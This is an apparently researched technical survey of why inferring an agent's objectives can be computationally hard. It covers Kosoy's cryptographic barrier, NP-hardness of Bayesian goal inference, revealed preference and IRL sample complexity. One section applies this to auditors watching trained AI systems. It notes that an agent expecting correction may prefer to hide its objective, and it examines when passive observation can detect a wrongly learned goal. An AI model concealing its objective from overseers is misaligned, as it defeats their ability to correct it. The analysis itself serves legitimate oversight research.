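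No single rule for computing a bit from x gives a hard-core bit for every one-way function. Wichs and Basu (2015) point out in *Lecture 7* that one could always append that bit to the function's output, which would reveal the bit but leave the function one-way. Oded Goldreich and Leonid Levin got around this in 1989 by using a random dot product. For any one-way function f and a random string t, the dot product x·t is hard-core even for someone who knows t. Equivalently, Wichs and Basu write that f(x), t and x·t together are computationally indistinguishable from f(x), t and a random bit. Goldreich notes in *Three XOR-Lemmas* that the same holds for functions with a trapdoor, which Kosoy's Gamemaster needs to decrypt.

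The proof shows that anyone who could predict the dot product could also decrypt. If a program given f(x) and t always predicted x·t correctly, its output for t = 100…0 would be the first bit of x, its output for t = 010…0 would be the second, and so on. A program that is right for only 90% of strings t might be wrong about those particular strings, so one instead runs it on a random t and on the same t with its first bit flipped. The correct answers differ exactly when the first bit of x is 1. Both predictions are right at least 80% of the time, so repeating the test with new random strings and taking a majority vote gives the bit.

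This method fails if the program is right only 75% of the time, because the chance that both predictions are right can fall to one half. Goldreich credits Charles Rackoff with a version that uses the program for only one side of each comparison. It draws ten random strings and tries all 1,024 possible sets of guesses for their dot products with x. Since x·(t combined with u) follows from x·t and x·u, ten correct guesses give the correct dot products for all 1,023 strings that can be formed by combining the ten. The program supplies only the other side of each comparison, and a small advantage over guessing is enough if one starts with somewhat more strings. Each set of guesses produces a candidate for x, which one can check by encrypting it.

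Trevisan (2002), in *Notes for Lecture 14*, proves the theorem for permutations, the case that Kosoy uses. The proof turns a program that correctly predicts the dot product with probability ½ + ε into one that inverts the function on at least a fraction ε/4 of inputs, in time polynomial in n and 1/ε. A program that predicted dot products with 51% accuracy could therefore be turned into one that decrypts at least one ciphertext in 400, which a secure scheme does not allow.

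*IRL is hard* states that all messages look random to the Student without spelling out the argument, but this follows from the theorem. Apart from the unopened ciphertext and its t, an episode consists of the opened string, its dot product and the choice of which ciphertext to open. These are random in a way that does not depend on α, so the Student could have generated them itself. If it could tell an episode with α = 0 from one with α = 1, it could therefore predict a hard-core bit.

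Watching more episodes does not help much, because the Gamemaster generates new keys each time. Suppose a Student could distinguish 1,000 episodes played with α = 0 from 1,000 played with α = 1. Switching α from 0 to 1 one episode at a time takes 1,000 steps, and at least one step must account for a thousandth or more of the Student's advantage. Anyone can generate keys, so the Student could simulate all the other episodes and tell the two values apart in a single episode with at least a thousandth of the original advantage. If the advantage in one episode is negligible, it therefore remains negligible over any polynomial number of episodes.

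### What not knowing α costs

Kosoy calculates that the Teacher's expected reward per episode is 3/4. The Teacher opens a ciphertext correctly every time and also gets the bonus half the time, so r₁ averages 3/2. The Adversary's random guess about the ciphertexts is right half the time, which subtracts 1/2 on average. The r₃ penalty is possible only when β = 0, and the Adversary then guesses the right number half the time, which subtracts another 1/4.

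A Student who takes over for one episode without knowing α can encrypt random strings, compute both dot products and open either ciphertext. Its only difficulty is picking the right ciphertext when β = 1. When the dot products differ, it does not know which one equals α, so it gets the bonus in only half of those episodes and risks the r₃ penalty in the other half.

| Average reward | Teacher | Student who does not know α |
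|---|---|---|
| r₁ | 3/2 | 5/4 |
| r₂ | −1/2 | −1/2 |
| r₃ | −1/4 | −3/8 |
| Total | 3/4 | 3/8 |

The Student earns half as much as the Teacher. It does no better than Kosoy's "Lazy Student", who ignores everything the Teacher did.

These figures assume that the Student acts only once. The Student chose both strings itself, so it can compute both dot products. If β = 0, it finds that they are equal, and since both are then 1 − α, it learns α. Neither ciphertext earns the bonus in that episode, but in the next one the Student can play as well as the Teacher. The chance of going ten episodes without β = 0 is less than one in a thousand. The Student would learn α from its own actions, though it would still learn nothing from watching the Teacher.

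The result therefore requires either a single trial or a change in the rules. Kosoy changes the rules for a version in which the Teacher and the Student take turns, with the Gamemaster setting β = 1 whenever the Student is in control. The Student then always finds two different dot products, whatever α is, and learns nothing from playing as long as it cannot see its rewards. A Student who knew α would average a reward of 3/2 per episode, and one who did not would average 3/4, again half as much.

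This change requires the environment to detect who is acting, so the barrier no longer holds if the Student can take control undetected, as Kosoy points out. The later *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* studies a related setup in which a learner chooses when to let an advisor decide.

### The Adversary and the problem of signalling

The Student's ignorance of α does not depend on the Adversary. With r₁ alone, the Teacher would average 3/2 and the ignorant Student 5/4, and the unopened ciphertext would still conceal α. Kosoy added the Adversary to make the Teacher's best strategy essentially unique. Without it, the Teacher could choose any x₁ and x₂, and when β = 0 it could open either ciphertext without reducing its reward. A Teacher who wanted the Student to know α could use these choices to signal it.

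Such a Teacher has a reason to do so in the setting of *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, where a human and a robot both receive the human's reward but the robot does not initially know what it is. A commenter on *IRL is hard* proposed that the Student ask the Teacher to spell out α through its next choice of i. The Teacher would give up one episode's reward to answer.

The Teacher gives up little reward by signalling α. Suppose it opens y₁ if α = 0 and y₂ if α = 1, regardless of the dot products. If the Adversary continues to guess at random, the Teacher earns 3/8 in that episode instead of 3/4. An Adversary who knew the plan could set h to match and reduce the Teacher's expected reward to 0, so the loss is at most 3/4. Under the rule that β = 1 whenever the Student acts, knowing α is worth 3/4 per episode to the Student, so the Student's gain in its first episode is enough to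 offset the Teacher's loss.

Kosoy's original post anticipated this, conceding that a sufficiently patient Teacher would accept a short-term loss to send a signal, "superficially invalidating the no-go result". But Kosoy argues that humans could not do this. They have an AI learn from their behaviour because they cannot write down their preferences formally, and for the same reason they cannot transmit those preferences in a code. The Teacher would also have to watch the Student and adapt its signals to what the Student understood, which Kosoy thinks is too much to ask of a fallible human operator.

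That reply is reasonable for human preferences, which are far more complicated than one bit. But the Adversary does less to discourage signalling than the post suggests, because the Teacher can send α without giving up any reward. When β = 0, the Teacher can use the first bit of y₁ to choose which ciphertext to open. If α = 0, it opens y₁ when the bit is 0 and y₂ when the bit is 1, and if α = 1, it does the reverse. That bit is random and the Adversary has to choose h before it sees the ciphertexts, so the Adversary's chance of guessing i is still one half and the Teacher's expected reward is still 3/4. Yet a Student who knows the code will see the choice match the α = 0 pattern in about 75% of episodes if α is 0 and about 25% if α is 1, so a few dozen episodes would be enough to tell which value α has.

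The penalty on the ciphertexts also has gaps. If the Adversary may choose an all-zero s, it can set g = 0 and win every time, so the rules have to exclude that string. With any other s, the Adversary is betting on the parity of some subset of the ciphertexts' bits. The first lemma Goldreich presents supports this test, because it shows that the strings are perfectly random if every such parity is perfectly balanced. However, the lemma allows strings to be far from random when each parity is only slightly unbalanced. For example, a Teacher could choose its strings so that y₁·y₂ = 0 every time. Anyone could notice this pattern, but the Adversary would gain little from it because no single parity would be unbalanced by more than about one part in 2ⁿ.

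The claim that every optimal Teacher looks the same to a polynomial-time observer is therefore too strong. What does hold is that at least one optimal Teacher hides α completely. That is enough for passive observation, where, as Kosoy remarks, uniqueness does not matter. The Teacher's arbitrary choices do have to be random, though. A Teacher that always opened y₁ when β = 0 would give α away the first time it opened y₂, because the Student would know that β = 1 and that the opened dot product was α. A Teacher that used the same two strings in every episode would reveal each of them on first opening it, and the Student could then compute the unopened dot product. (A Teacher that wanted the Student to know α could also simply publish the unopened string, which the Student could check by encrypting it.)

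### If only one-way functions exist

Public-key encryption requires more than a one-way function, since someone must hold a key that makes inversion easy. One-way functions may exist even if public-key encryption does not. Kosoy notes that the result would still hold in that case, but the environment would require much more computation. Without a private key, the Gamemaster would have to find x₁ and x₂ by brute force, which takes exponential time.

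This makes the result much less relevant to the real world, because in the weaker version the environment performs the computation that the Student cannot, and does so in every episode, whereas in the original version only the Student's inference is slow. The function would also have to be one-to-one for the argument above to show that the data determine α. If several strings shared a ciphertext, some might have a dot product of 0 with t and others a dot product of 1. Even an observer with unlimited computing power could not then determine α from the unopened ciphertext.

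The failure of cryptography would not make inverse reinforcement learning easy either. Kosoy sees no way to use the absence of one-way functions to construct a polynomial-time algorithm that works well in every polynomial-time environment, and doubts that such an algorithm exists.

### From a human Teacher to a trained agent

Kosoy was writing about an AI that learns what a human wants, so the Teacher stood for the human and the Student for the AI. The roles reverse when a human auditor watches a trained AI system. The AI is then the Teacher, and the auditor, probably with software to help, is the Student.

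The proof holds whoever plays the Teacher and the Student, provided that the Teacher follows the stated strategy, the Student runs in polynomial time and only watches, and the encryption is secure. It may even suit a machine Teacher better, because a trained agent with ordinary software could easily encrypt 256-bit strings, which no human could do without a computer. In this environment, then, an auditor who only watches can fail to learn an objective that the agent's behaviour determines. If public-key encryption is secure, therefore, no algorithm can efficiently recover objectives from passive observation in every polynomial-time environment, even given how the agent plans.

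Kosoy's reply about signalling applies less well when the agent being studied is a machine. A machine could manage a code that a human could not. Whether it would use one depends on whether it gains from being understood, and an agent that expects its developers to correct its objective may prefer to hide it. The auditor also has options that a machine studying a human lacks, such as rerunning the agent on chosen inputs or examining its weights, and the proof does not cover an observer who uses them.

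A further difference concerns the case that auditors worry about most, in which an agent learns an objective its developers did not intend. The Gamemaster has to know α, because when β = 0 it sets both dot products to 1 − α. Suppose that developers build the game with α = 0, but the agent they train in it pursues the objective for α = 1, which is to open a ciphertext whose dot product is 1. When β = 1, one of the two ciphertexts qualifies, and the agent opens it. When β = 0, both dot products are 1 − 0 = 1, so the agent can open either. The opened dot product is therefore 1 every time. An agent with the intended objective would produce a random mixture of 0s and 1s, with a 1 in 1,024 chance of ten 1s in a row.

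The game therefore hides the agent's objective only when it agrees with the Gamemaster's. An auditor could tell that an agent had learned the wrong value of α just by watching about a dozen episodes. Hiding a wrongly learned objective would require the Gamemaster's messages to depend on the objective the agent actually learned, which the developers may not know, rather than the one they trained it to have.

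## The case that inferring goals is NP-hard without any cryptography

Kosoy's barrier requires secure encryption and an environment with access to the agent's objective. Cognitive scientists studying how people infer each other's goals so quickly have found a hardness result that requires neither. They showed that inferring goals is NP-hard under a leading mathematical account of that ability, though the result covers only the worst case.

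### Bayesian inverse planning

People often describe vision as "inverse graphics", because it recovers a scene from an image. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, treat the understanding of actions in the same way. An observer who knows how goals lead to actions can reason backwards with Bayes' rule:

Pr(goals | actions, environment) ∝ Pr(actions | goals, environment) × Pr(goals | environment).

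The first factor on the right is the planner, which gives the probability that an agent with those goals would act this way. The second is the prior, or how common those goals are. The observer picks the goals with the highest product. Because the observer knows the planner, Armstrong and Mindermann's no-free-lunch theorem does not apply.

Baker and colleagues tested the idea on people who watched an agent move through a maze and judged which of three places it was heading for. *How Action Understanding can be Rational, Bayesian and Tractable* (Blokpoel, 2010) shows that the models used for these experiments are easy to compute. In these models, the agent has a single goal, a goal that can change, or a main goal with subgoals, but never two unrelated goals at once.

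People often have several goals at once. In Blokpoel's example, a mother hears her son's stomach rumble, then sees him reject a sour apple and happily eat a chocolate bar. She infers that he was hungry and wanted something sweet. A single variable could list every combination of goals, but the list would grow exponentially with the number of goals. Blokpoel therefore gives each goal its own variable, lets each action depend on any of them, and asks for the most probable setting of all the goal variables. This version is NP-hard, even if every variable has only two values.

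### The reduction from satisfiability

The proof turns a logical formula into an agent. An example is the formula "(G₁ or not G₂ or not G₃) and (G₃ or G₄ or not G₅)", which has two clauses.

1. Each variable becomes a goal that the agent has or lacks, with even odds.
2. Each clause becomes an action. The agent takes it if its goals make the clause true, and otherwise does not.
3. The observer sees the agent take every action.

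A combination of goals that makes any clause false now has probability zero, so finding a possible combination means finding one that satisfies the formula. Here the five goals allow 32 combinations. The first action excludes the four in which the agent has G₂ and G₃ but lacks G₁, and the second excludes the four in which it has G₅ but lacks G₃ and G₄. That leaves 24, all equally probable. If no combination works, the observer should report that no goals fit. *Intentional communication* (van Rooij, Kwisthout and colleagues, 2011) includes this answer in its definition of the problem.

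The agent can choose each action quickly, since it checks at most three of its goals first. The observer sees every state and action and knows which goals are possible, how common they are and how they produce behaviour. As in Kosoy's game, the only slow step is inferring the agent's goals from this information.

In the small example, the behaviour does not determine the goals, because 24 combinations fit equally well. The problem remains hard when only one combination fits, which matters more because a correct answer is then not just one guess among many. Leslie Valiant and Vijay Vazirani published a proof in 1986 that a polynomial-time algorithm for satisfiability formulas with exactly one working setting would give a randomised polynomial-time algorithm for every problem in NP. Blokpoel's reduction turns each of these formulas into an agent whose behaviour determines its goals with certainty.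 Unless every problem in NP has a fast randomised algorithm, no polynomial-time observer can always find those goals.

### Which restrictions make the problem easy

An NP-hard problem can still be easy when some quantity is small. It is "fixed-parameter tractable" for that quantity if the running time can grow very quickly with the quantity but grows only as a fixed power of the input's length. Blokpoel's thesis argued that a small number of goals was enough to make goal inference tractable. *Mindshaping the world can make mindreading tractable* (Zeppi and Blokpoel, 2017) reports stricter conditions from the journal paper *A computational-level explanation of the speed of goal inference* (Blokpoel, Wareham and colleagues, 2013).

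| Quantities that are small | Tractable? |
|---|---|
| Number of goals; values per goal | Yes |
| Values per goal; improbability of the best explanation | Yes |
| Number of goals; number of observed actions; options per action | No |
| Values per goal; number of observed actions; options per action | No |

The first row needs both restrictions to keep the number of combinations small enough to search. Ten yes-or-no goals allow 1,024 combinations, which a computer can try one by one, but ten goals with 1,000 possible values each allow 10³⁰, which is too many.

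The condition in the second row, that the best explanation has probability at least p, makes inference easier if p is the probability that an agent has those goals and also behaves as observed. An observer can then build up combinations one goal at a time and drop any partial combination whose probability falls below p. At most 1/p combinations survive each stage, because their probabilities add up to no more than 1. This method does not work if p is the probability of the goals given the behaviour. When a formula with k variables has exactly one solution, the correct goals have probability 1 given the behaviour, but only one agent in 2ᵏ has those goals. If certainty given the behaviour made inference easy, it would also make Valiant and Vazirani's formulas easy to solve. Van Rooij and colleagues describe the condition as low ambiguity, which is too broad because unambiguous behaviour can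 still be hard to interpret if the observer had no reason to expect those goals.

An agent that wants an observer to understand it also faces a hard problem. Van Rooij and colleagues model a sender who pursues ordinary goals while choosing actions that will lead a receiver to infer a message, like a driver who signals to another car while staying on the road. Choosing the actions and inferring the message are both NP-hard. The receiver's problem becomes tractable if the sender has few ordinary goals and few things to communicate, but the sender's becomes tractable only if the sequence of actions is also short. A cooperative agent might therefore be unable to work out which actions would reveal its goals.

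### Whether approximation helps

Finding goals that are nearly as probable as the best ones is no easier in the reduction, because every combination with a probability above zero satisfies the formula. An algorithm that always came within a factor of two, or even a million, of the best probability would therefore solve satisfiability. Blokpoel cites a 1998 proof by Abdelbar and Hedetniemi that approximating the most probable explanation is intractable for Bayesian networks in general.

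Some simulations find good approximations quickly by drawing random samples. Van Rooij and colleagues reply that such successes cannot extend to every input and must depend on special features of the inputs tested. They similarly conclude that, since people infer goals quickly, the situations people meet must have some structure that the general model leaves out. Zeppi and Blokpoel consider whether shared customs could supply this structure by making behaviour more uniform. Customs might limit how many goals people pursue at once, but Zeppi and Blokpoel find no known social mechanism that limits the number of values per goal, and both tractable cases need that limit.

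### Methods that work on lists of goals

Goal inference also requires computation that the reduction leaves out. To judge how well a goal explains some behaviour, the observer has to know how an agent with that goal would plan, and planning can be slow. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) reduces this computation by assuming that the agent cannot plan far ahead. The agent searches for a while, follows the best partial plan it has found, and searches again when the plan runs out or something unexpected happens.

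Their algorithm, sequential inverse plan search, keeps a collection of hypotheses, each consisting of a goal and a partial plan. After every observed action, it gives more weight to hypotheses that predicted the action. It plans further only for hypotheses whose plans have run out, and it occasionally replaces unlikely hypotheses with new ones. It can also infer a goal that the agent fails to reach. In one test, an agent wants a blue gem behind locked doors but wastes a key and gets stuck, and the algorithm still identifies the blue gem as the agent's goal.

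Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared the algorithm with a Bayesian form of IRL that computes a policy for every candidate goal in advance. The table gives how often each method ranked the true goal first after three quarters of the actions, and the average computing time per action.

| Task | Goals | States | Inverse plan search | Bayesian IRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 3 | 125 | 67%, 2.6 s | 92%, 0.2 s |
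| Doors, keys and gems | 3 | about 10⁵ | 74%, 0.9 s | 33%, 154 s |
| Spelling with blocks | 5 | about 10⁵ | 91%, 4.2 s | 56%, 64 s |
| Attacks on computer servers | 20 | about 10³⁰ | 87%, 28 s | 5%, 1,069 s |

On the gem and server tasks, Bayesian IRL did no better than chance because it ran out of computation before its policies were any good. When Zhi-Xuan and colleagues gave it the agent's route in advance, which no real observer could have, it scored 80%, 96% and 100% on the three larger tasks. So the advantage of inverse plan search is that it needs less computation. Part of the test data came from the same model of planning that inverse plan search assumes. On routes from five human volunteers, it identified the goal 79% of the time in the gem task and 73% in the block task.

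All of this is consistent with the hardness result, because each task supplied a short list of goals. The server task had 20, but an attacker who can target any combination of ten servers already has 1,024 options. For a fixed planning effort, the computation needed to check every goal grows only in proportion to the number of goals, but that number can grow exponentially.

*Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by generating likely goals instead of listing them all. An observer watches someone stack lettered blocks and has to guess the word. Nine to eleven blocks can spell about 150 to 800 English words. The algorithm proposes words that would complete the letters stacked so far, then uses inverse planning to discard those that the person's actions make unlikely. If someone puts "i" on top of "nk", "pink" is a natural guess. If the person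 then puts "t" on top of the "p" block, "pink" becomes unlikely, since the "t" would have to come off again.

According to the 2024 study, this method was about as accurate as checking every word, but considered far fewer. Its guesses were also closer to those of 100 human participants than the guesses from either exhaustive checking or word completion alone, and were closest when it kept only two hypotheses at a time. Like the participants, it could be misled when the first few moves pointed to the wrong word.

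The reduction in computation depends on knowing which goals are common. The word generator was trained on the frequencies of English words, so it had a good chance of proposing the right word. An observer examining a trained agent has no comparable list of objectives and their frequencies. An objective that nobody expected might never be included among the hypotheses, however well it explained the behaviour.

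### Finding a utility function for a shopper

Economists have studied a similar problem, called revealed preference, since the 1930s. They ask whether some utility function explains all of a shopper's purchases at different prices. Suppose a shopper buys the following baskets in two weeks.

| | Price of an apple | Price of a loaf | Basket | Cost | Cost of the other week's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
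| Week 1 | £1 | £2 | 1 apple, 2 loaves | £5 | £4 |
| Week 2 | £2 | £1 | 2 apples, 1 loaf | £5 | £4 |

Each week the shopper could have bought the other basket and had £1 left over. So the first week's purchase reveals a preference for the first basket, and the second week's reveals the opposite. No utility function that rises with the amount of each good can explain both.

In general, one draws an arrow from each basket to every other basket that the shopper could have afforded at the time. Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a utility function explains the data exactly when the arrows never form a loop. (With ties the condition needs slightly more care.) Checking for loops is quick, and He and Hu (2026), in *A Polynomial-Time Test for Peak-Oriented Rationalizability*, credit Hal Varian with the polynomial-time method, published in 1982, that also produces a utility function. If the shopper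 bought basket xᵢ at prices pᵢ, one looks for numbers Uᵢ and positive numbers λᵢ such that, for every pair of purchases i and k,

Uₖ ≤ Uᵢ + λᵢ pᵢ·(xₖ − xᵢ).

These are linear inequalities, which a computer can solve in polynomial time. Given a solution, the utility of any basket x is the smallest value of Uᵢ + λᵢ pᵢ·(x − xᵢ) over all the purchases. Many other utility functions also fit, so the method shows that the shopper could have been maximising a utility function but doesn't identify which one.

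Real shoppers usually fail the test, and an economist may then ask for the smallest number of purchases to discard so that the rest are consistent. Someone observing an agent could similarly assume that it optimises apart from a few slips, and ask which actions were the slips. *Testing Consumer Rationality using Perfect Graphs and Oriented Discs* (Boodaghians and Vetta, 2015) shows that the difficulty depends on the number of goods. With two goods, every loop contains a pair of purchases that contradict each other directly, as in the table above. Discarding at least one purchase from each contradictory pair is therefore enough, and the geometry of two goods allows a polynomial-time method for choosing the fewest. With three goods, longer loops can occur without any contradictory pair, and the problem becomes NP-complete.

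With as many goods as purchases, any pattern of arrows can arise. The best approximation method that Boodaghians and Vetta report for this case may discard more purchases than necessary, by a factor that grows in proportion to log n × log log n, where n is the number of purchases. Unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee to discard at most 1.36 times the minimum number of purchases.

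Knowing more about the form of the utility function does not always make the problem easier. Economists often assume that the function is separable, which roughly means that a shopper's preferences among foods, for example, do not depend on which clothes they buy. He and Hu note that testing whether a separable utility function fits the data is NP-complete, even though the test without that restriction is easy.

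### Explaining choices by several objectives

An observer could suppose that the agent has several objectives and applies different ones in different situations, instead of discarding the choices that do not fit. Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler proposed such a model in 2002, in which the agent has several rankings of the options and uses one of them for each menu. Alcantud, Cantone and colleagues (2022) explain in *Rationalization of indecisive choice behavior by majoritarian ballots* that this model can account for any choices, since each menu could have its own ranking. An explanation is therefore interesting only if it needs few rankings.

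Deciding whether a given number of rankings is enough is NP-complete. The proof translates the problem of colouring a map so that no two neighbouring countries share a colour. Each country has a menu containing itself, its neighbours and an extra item that the agent never chooses, and the agent always picks the country the menu belongs to. The agent then picks France over Germany from France's menu and Germany over France from Germany's, so no single ranking can explain both choices. But one ranking can explain the choices for any group of countries in which no two are neighbours, by putting them all at the top. The number of rankings needed therefore equals the number of colours needed, and deciding whether three colours are enough for a map is known to be NP-complete.

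He and Hu's September 2026 paper finds an easy problem and a hard one in the same survey data. In these surveys, people answer the same questions over several rounds, each time under a different constraint that makes them trade one answer off against another. The economist Avner Seror used such surveys to study the political preferences of French respondents. Each person is assumed to have an ideal set of answers, the "peak", which the observer does not know. The peak's position determines which direction the person would have liked to move from each round's answers. With n rounds there could be 2ⁿ patterns of directions, and each needs its own test for loops.

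He and Hu prove that at most 2(m + 1)n patterns matter for a survey with m questions and n rounds, apart from n special cases in which the peak coincides with an answer already given. For 10 questions and 20 rounds, this reduces more than a million patterns to at most 440. An observer can therefore decide in polynomial time whether any peak and utility function fit the answers, and compute them if they exist.

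But finding the largest set of rounds that fits is NP-hard. The proof converts T purchases by a shopper into a survey with 2T + 1 rounds, of which T + 1 serve only to restrict where the peak can be. The largest consistent set of rounds is then T + 1 larger than the largest consistent set of purchases, so finding one gives the other. In both problems, it is easy to fit a utility function to a perfectly consistent agent, but a few inconsistent choices are enough to make the best fit hard to find.

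### Prediction and utilities that are hard to maximise

A utility function that fits past purchases may not predict future ones. *Efficiently Learning from Revealed Preference* (Zadimoghaddam and Roth, 2012) cites a result by Beigman and Vohra that if the utility function is known only to rise with the amount of each good, no finite number of purchases guarantees useful predictions. The obstacle in that case is a lack of data. If each good instead has a fixed value per unit, the paper gives a polynomial-time algorithm. Whenever the shopper buys more of one good than another, the ratio of their prices limits the ratio of their values. With n goods, a number of purchases roughly proportional to n² narrows these ratios enough to predict most later choices.

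Maximising a utility function can be intractable, for example when the goods interact in complicated ways. Echenique, Golovin and Wierman found that no finite set of purchases can show that a shopper is maximising an intractable function, because if any utility function explains the data, so does one that is easy to maximise. Zadimoghaddam and Roth point out that the easy function cannot also predict the future choices of a shopper who really does maximise an intractable one, because maximising the easy function would then be a fast way of maximising the intractable one. So if a learner efficiently predicts an agent's choices by maximising the utility function it has attributed to the agent, that function must be tractable to maximise, at least in the situations where its predictions hold.

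A trained network produces each action in polynomial time, so if its actions maximise some utility, that utility is easy to maximise in the situations the network handles. An observer may still be unable to find that utility, as with the goals in Blokpoel's reduction.

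## The view that objectives can be recovered efficiently under stated assumptions

Much of the theory of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) assumes that the agent plans optimally, or departs from optimality in a known way, and that its world has few enough states to list one by one. Under these assumptions, finding rewards that explain the agent's behaviour takes polynomial time, and theorists have worked out how much data an observer needs.

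### Solving for the reward in a finite world

Planning is awkward because Bellman's equation contains a maximum over actions. An observer who knows the agent's policy can skip that step, since the policy already gives the chosen action. The value of a fixed policy is a linear function of the rewards. If R lists the reward of each state and P holds the transition probabilities under the policy, then V = R + γPV, so V = (I − γP)⁻¹R. The policy is optimal if, in every state s, the agent's own action leads on average to a next state at least as valuable as any other action a would:

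(P(s) − Pₐ(s)) · (I − γP)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

Here P(s) and Pₐ(s) are the probabilities of each next state under the two actions. Komanduru and Honorio write the condition this way in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) and trace it to Ng and Russell. Only R is unknown, so with n states and k actions the observer has n(k − 1) linear inequalities in n unknowns, which a computer can solve in polynomial time.

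Suppose a porch, a hall and a library stand in a row. At each step an agent stays or walks to a neighbouring room, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The agent always walks towards the library and then stays there. If the rewards per step in the porch, hall and library are p, h and l, the library has value 10l, the hall h + 9l, and the porch p + 0.9h + 8.1l.

- The agent prefers the library to the hall, so 10l ≥ h + 9l, which simplifies to h ≤ l.
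- On the porch it prefers walking to the hall over staying, so h + 9l ≥ p + 0.9h + 8.1l, which simplifies to p ≤ 0.1h + 0.9l.

The other comparisons follow from these two, so the rewards that explain the behaviour are exactly those that satisfy both. If the library has a reward of 1 and the hall has a reward of 0, the porch can have any reward up to 0.9. With a porch reward near 0.9, the agent gives up a fairly good porch and crosses a worthless hall to reach a slightly better library.

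To pick one reward, Ng and Russell add up the margins by which the agent's action beats the next best in each state, subtract λ times the total size of the rewards, and maximise the result. This is still a linear program. With rewards limited to the range from −1 to 1, the three-room example gives:

| Weight λ on small rewards | Porch | Hall | Library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
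| 1 to 1.9 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| 1.9 to 2.9 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Above 2.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The behaviour is the same in all four rows, so the observer selects between them by choosing λ. Most people would guess the third row.

If the observer has to estimate the transition probabilities from samples, the inequalities will be slightly wrong. Komanduru and Honorio show that a number of samples proportional to n² log(nk)/β² is enough to find a reward that makes the policy optimal under the true transition probabilities. Their result requires that some reward, scaled so that its absolute values add up to 1, makes the agent's action better than every alternative by a margin of at least β in every state. Without this margin, a small estimation error can turn a tie into a preference for the wrong action, and no finite number of samples guarantees a correct result. For example, an agent that moves back and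 forth forever between two rooms has no margin, because its behaviour is optimal only when both rooms have equal rewards, and equal rewards make all other behaviour optimal too.

### The feasible reward set and what it costs to learn

Another approach is to recover every reward that fits. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study this "feasible reward set" for tasks that last H steps. The set has an explicit formula. A reward r makes the policy optimal exactly when one can write it as

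r(s, a) = V(s) − (expected V of the next state) − A(s, a),

where V assigns any number to each state at each step, with 0 after the last step. A is zero for actions the agent takes and any non-negative number for actions it never takes. The V terms are the potential-based shaping described earlier, and the A terms are the gaps between good and bad actions that an optimal policy does not reveal. An observer who knows the transition probabilities and which actions the agent uses can therefore write down the whole set at once.

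Metelli and colleagues ask how many samples an observer needs when it does not know the transition probabilities but can place the agent and the environment in any state it likes. Rewards lie between −1 and 1. The estimated set is accurate to within ε if every reward in the true set lies within ε of one in the estimated set, and the reverse. To achieve this with probability 1 − δ, any method needs, in the worst case, a number of samples of order

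H³SA(log(1/δ) + S)/ε²,

where S is the number of states and A the number of actions.

| Factor | Reason |
|---|---|
| S × A × H | The observer has to learn what each action does in each state at each step. |
| H² | An error in one transition probability can affect up to H later rewards, and the samples needed grow with the square of the precision required. |
| 1/ε² | Halving the error takes four times as many samples. |
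| log(1/δ) | The chance of a misleading sample falls exponentially as samples accumulate, so extra confidence is cheap. |
| S, inside the brackets | The estimate has to work for every possible V, so the observer needs the whole distribution over S next states. |

If the transition rule is the same at every step, the observer can pool samples from different steps, and H³ becomes H². With the theorem's constants, a hard world with 100 states, 5 actions and 20 steps needs at least 8.7 million samples for an accuracy of 0.1 and 99% confidence. The S inside the brackets accounts for almost all of them.

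A simple method matches the bound up to logarithmic factors. It samples every combination of state, action and step equally often, counts the results, and stops when its error bars are small enough. The computation is little more than counting, so its running time is also polynomial in S, A and H.

Restricting the rewards can make the estimate less stable, although researchers often do so to reduce ambiguity. Suppose an agent prefers a button that leads to room X slightly more than half the time, and otherwise to room Y, over one that leads to X or Y with equal probability. If rewards depend only on the room, the agent must like X at least as much as Y. But if the observer estimates the first button's chance of leading to X as slightly below one half, the observer will infer that the agent likes Y at least as much as X. Metelli and colleagues use a similar example to show that an arbitrarily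 small estimation error can move the set of rewards inferred under this restriction by a distance of 1. This does not happen without the restriction, because the observer can also explain the choice by a reward for pressing the button itself. They find similar jumps when the reward must be the same at every step, and when the agent's actions must be better than the alternatives by a fixed margin.

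### Recorded behaviour and transfer to another world

An auditor often has only recordings, in which some states rarely appear. Zhao, Wang and Bai (2024), in *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?*, give what they believe is the first guarantee for this case. In each recorded state, the auditor sees either what the agent does there or whether the recorded action is one the agent would take. The algorithm estimates transition probabilities by counting and puts them into the formula for the feasible set. It then subtracts a penalty from each estimated reward, with larger penalties where data are scarce, so that with high probability no estimate exceeds the reward it estimates. Without the penalty, an overestimate could lead a planner to a state that the recordings barely cover.

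The number of episodes needed is at most of order H⁴S²C*/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors, and the running time is also polynomial. C* measures coverage by comparing how often a policy of interest visits each state and takes each action with how often the recordings do. If the policy does something that the recordings never show, C* is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. If the recordings come from the agent itself and the observer cares only about the value of the agent's own policy, C* is 1. An observer who has only the agent's own episodes therefore gets accurate rewards along the agent's usual path but no guarantee elsewhere.

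A second algorithm lets the observer explore the world first and ask what the agent would do in each state it reaches. The number of actions, A, then replaces C*, and the guarantee covers every policy. However, the theorem applies only when ε is below 1/(H⁹(SA)⁶). In the example with 100 states, that is about 10⁻²⁸, so although the result is polynomial, nobody could collect enough data to reach that accuracy.

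Zhao and colleagues conclude that IRL is not much harder than ordinary reinforcement learning, where the learner is given the reward and looks for a good policy. They also prove that the recovered rewards can transfer to a world with different transition probabilities, and that the number of samples stays polynomial if the two worlds are similar by a measure modelled on C*.

An agent's behaviour may still fit several rewards that imply different behaviour once the world changes. For any given V and A, the guarantee is that the estimated reward is nearly as good a guide in the new world as the true reward built from the same V and A. The observer will therefore recover accurate estimates of all these rewards, but the guarantee does not identify which V and A belong to the agent.

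### Agents that randomise in a known way

Many recent results assume a maximum-entropy planner, which maximises its reward plus a bonus for keeping its choices random. It picks each action with probability proportional to exp(Q), where Q is the action's long-run value including future bonuses. Economists derive the same formula by assuming that random shocks affect a person's tastes.

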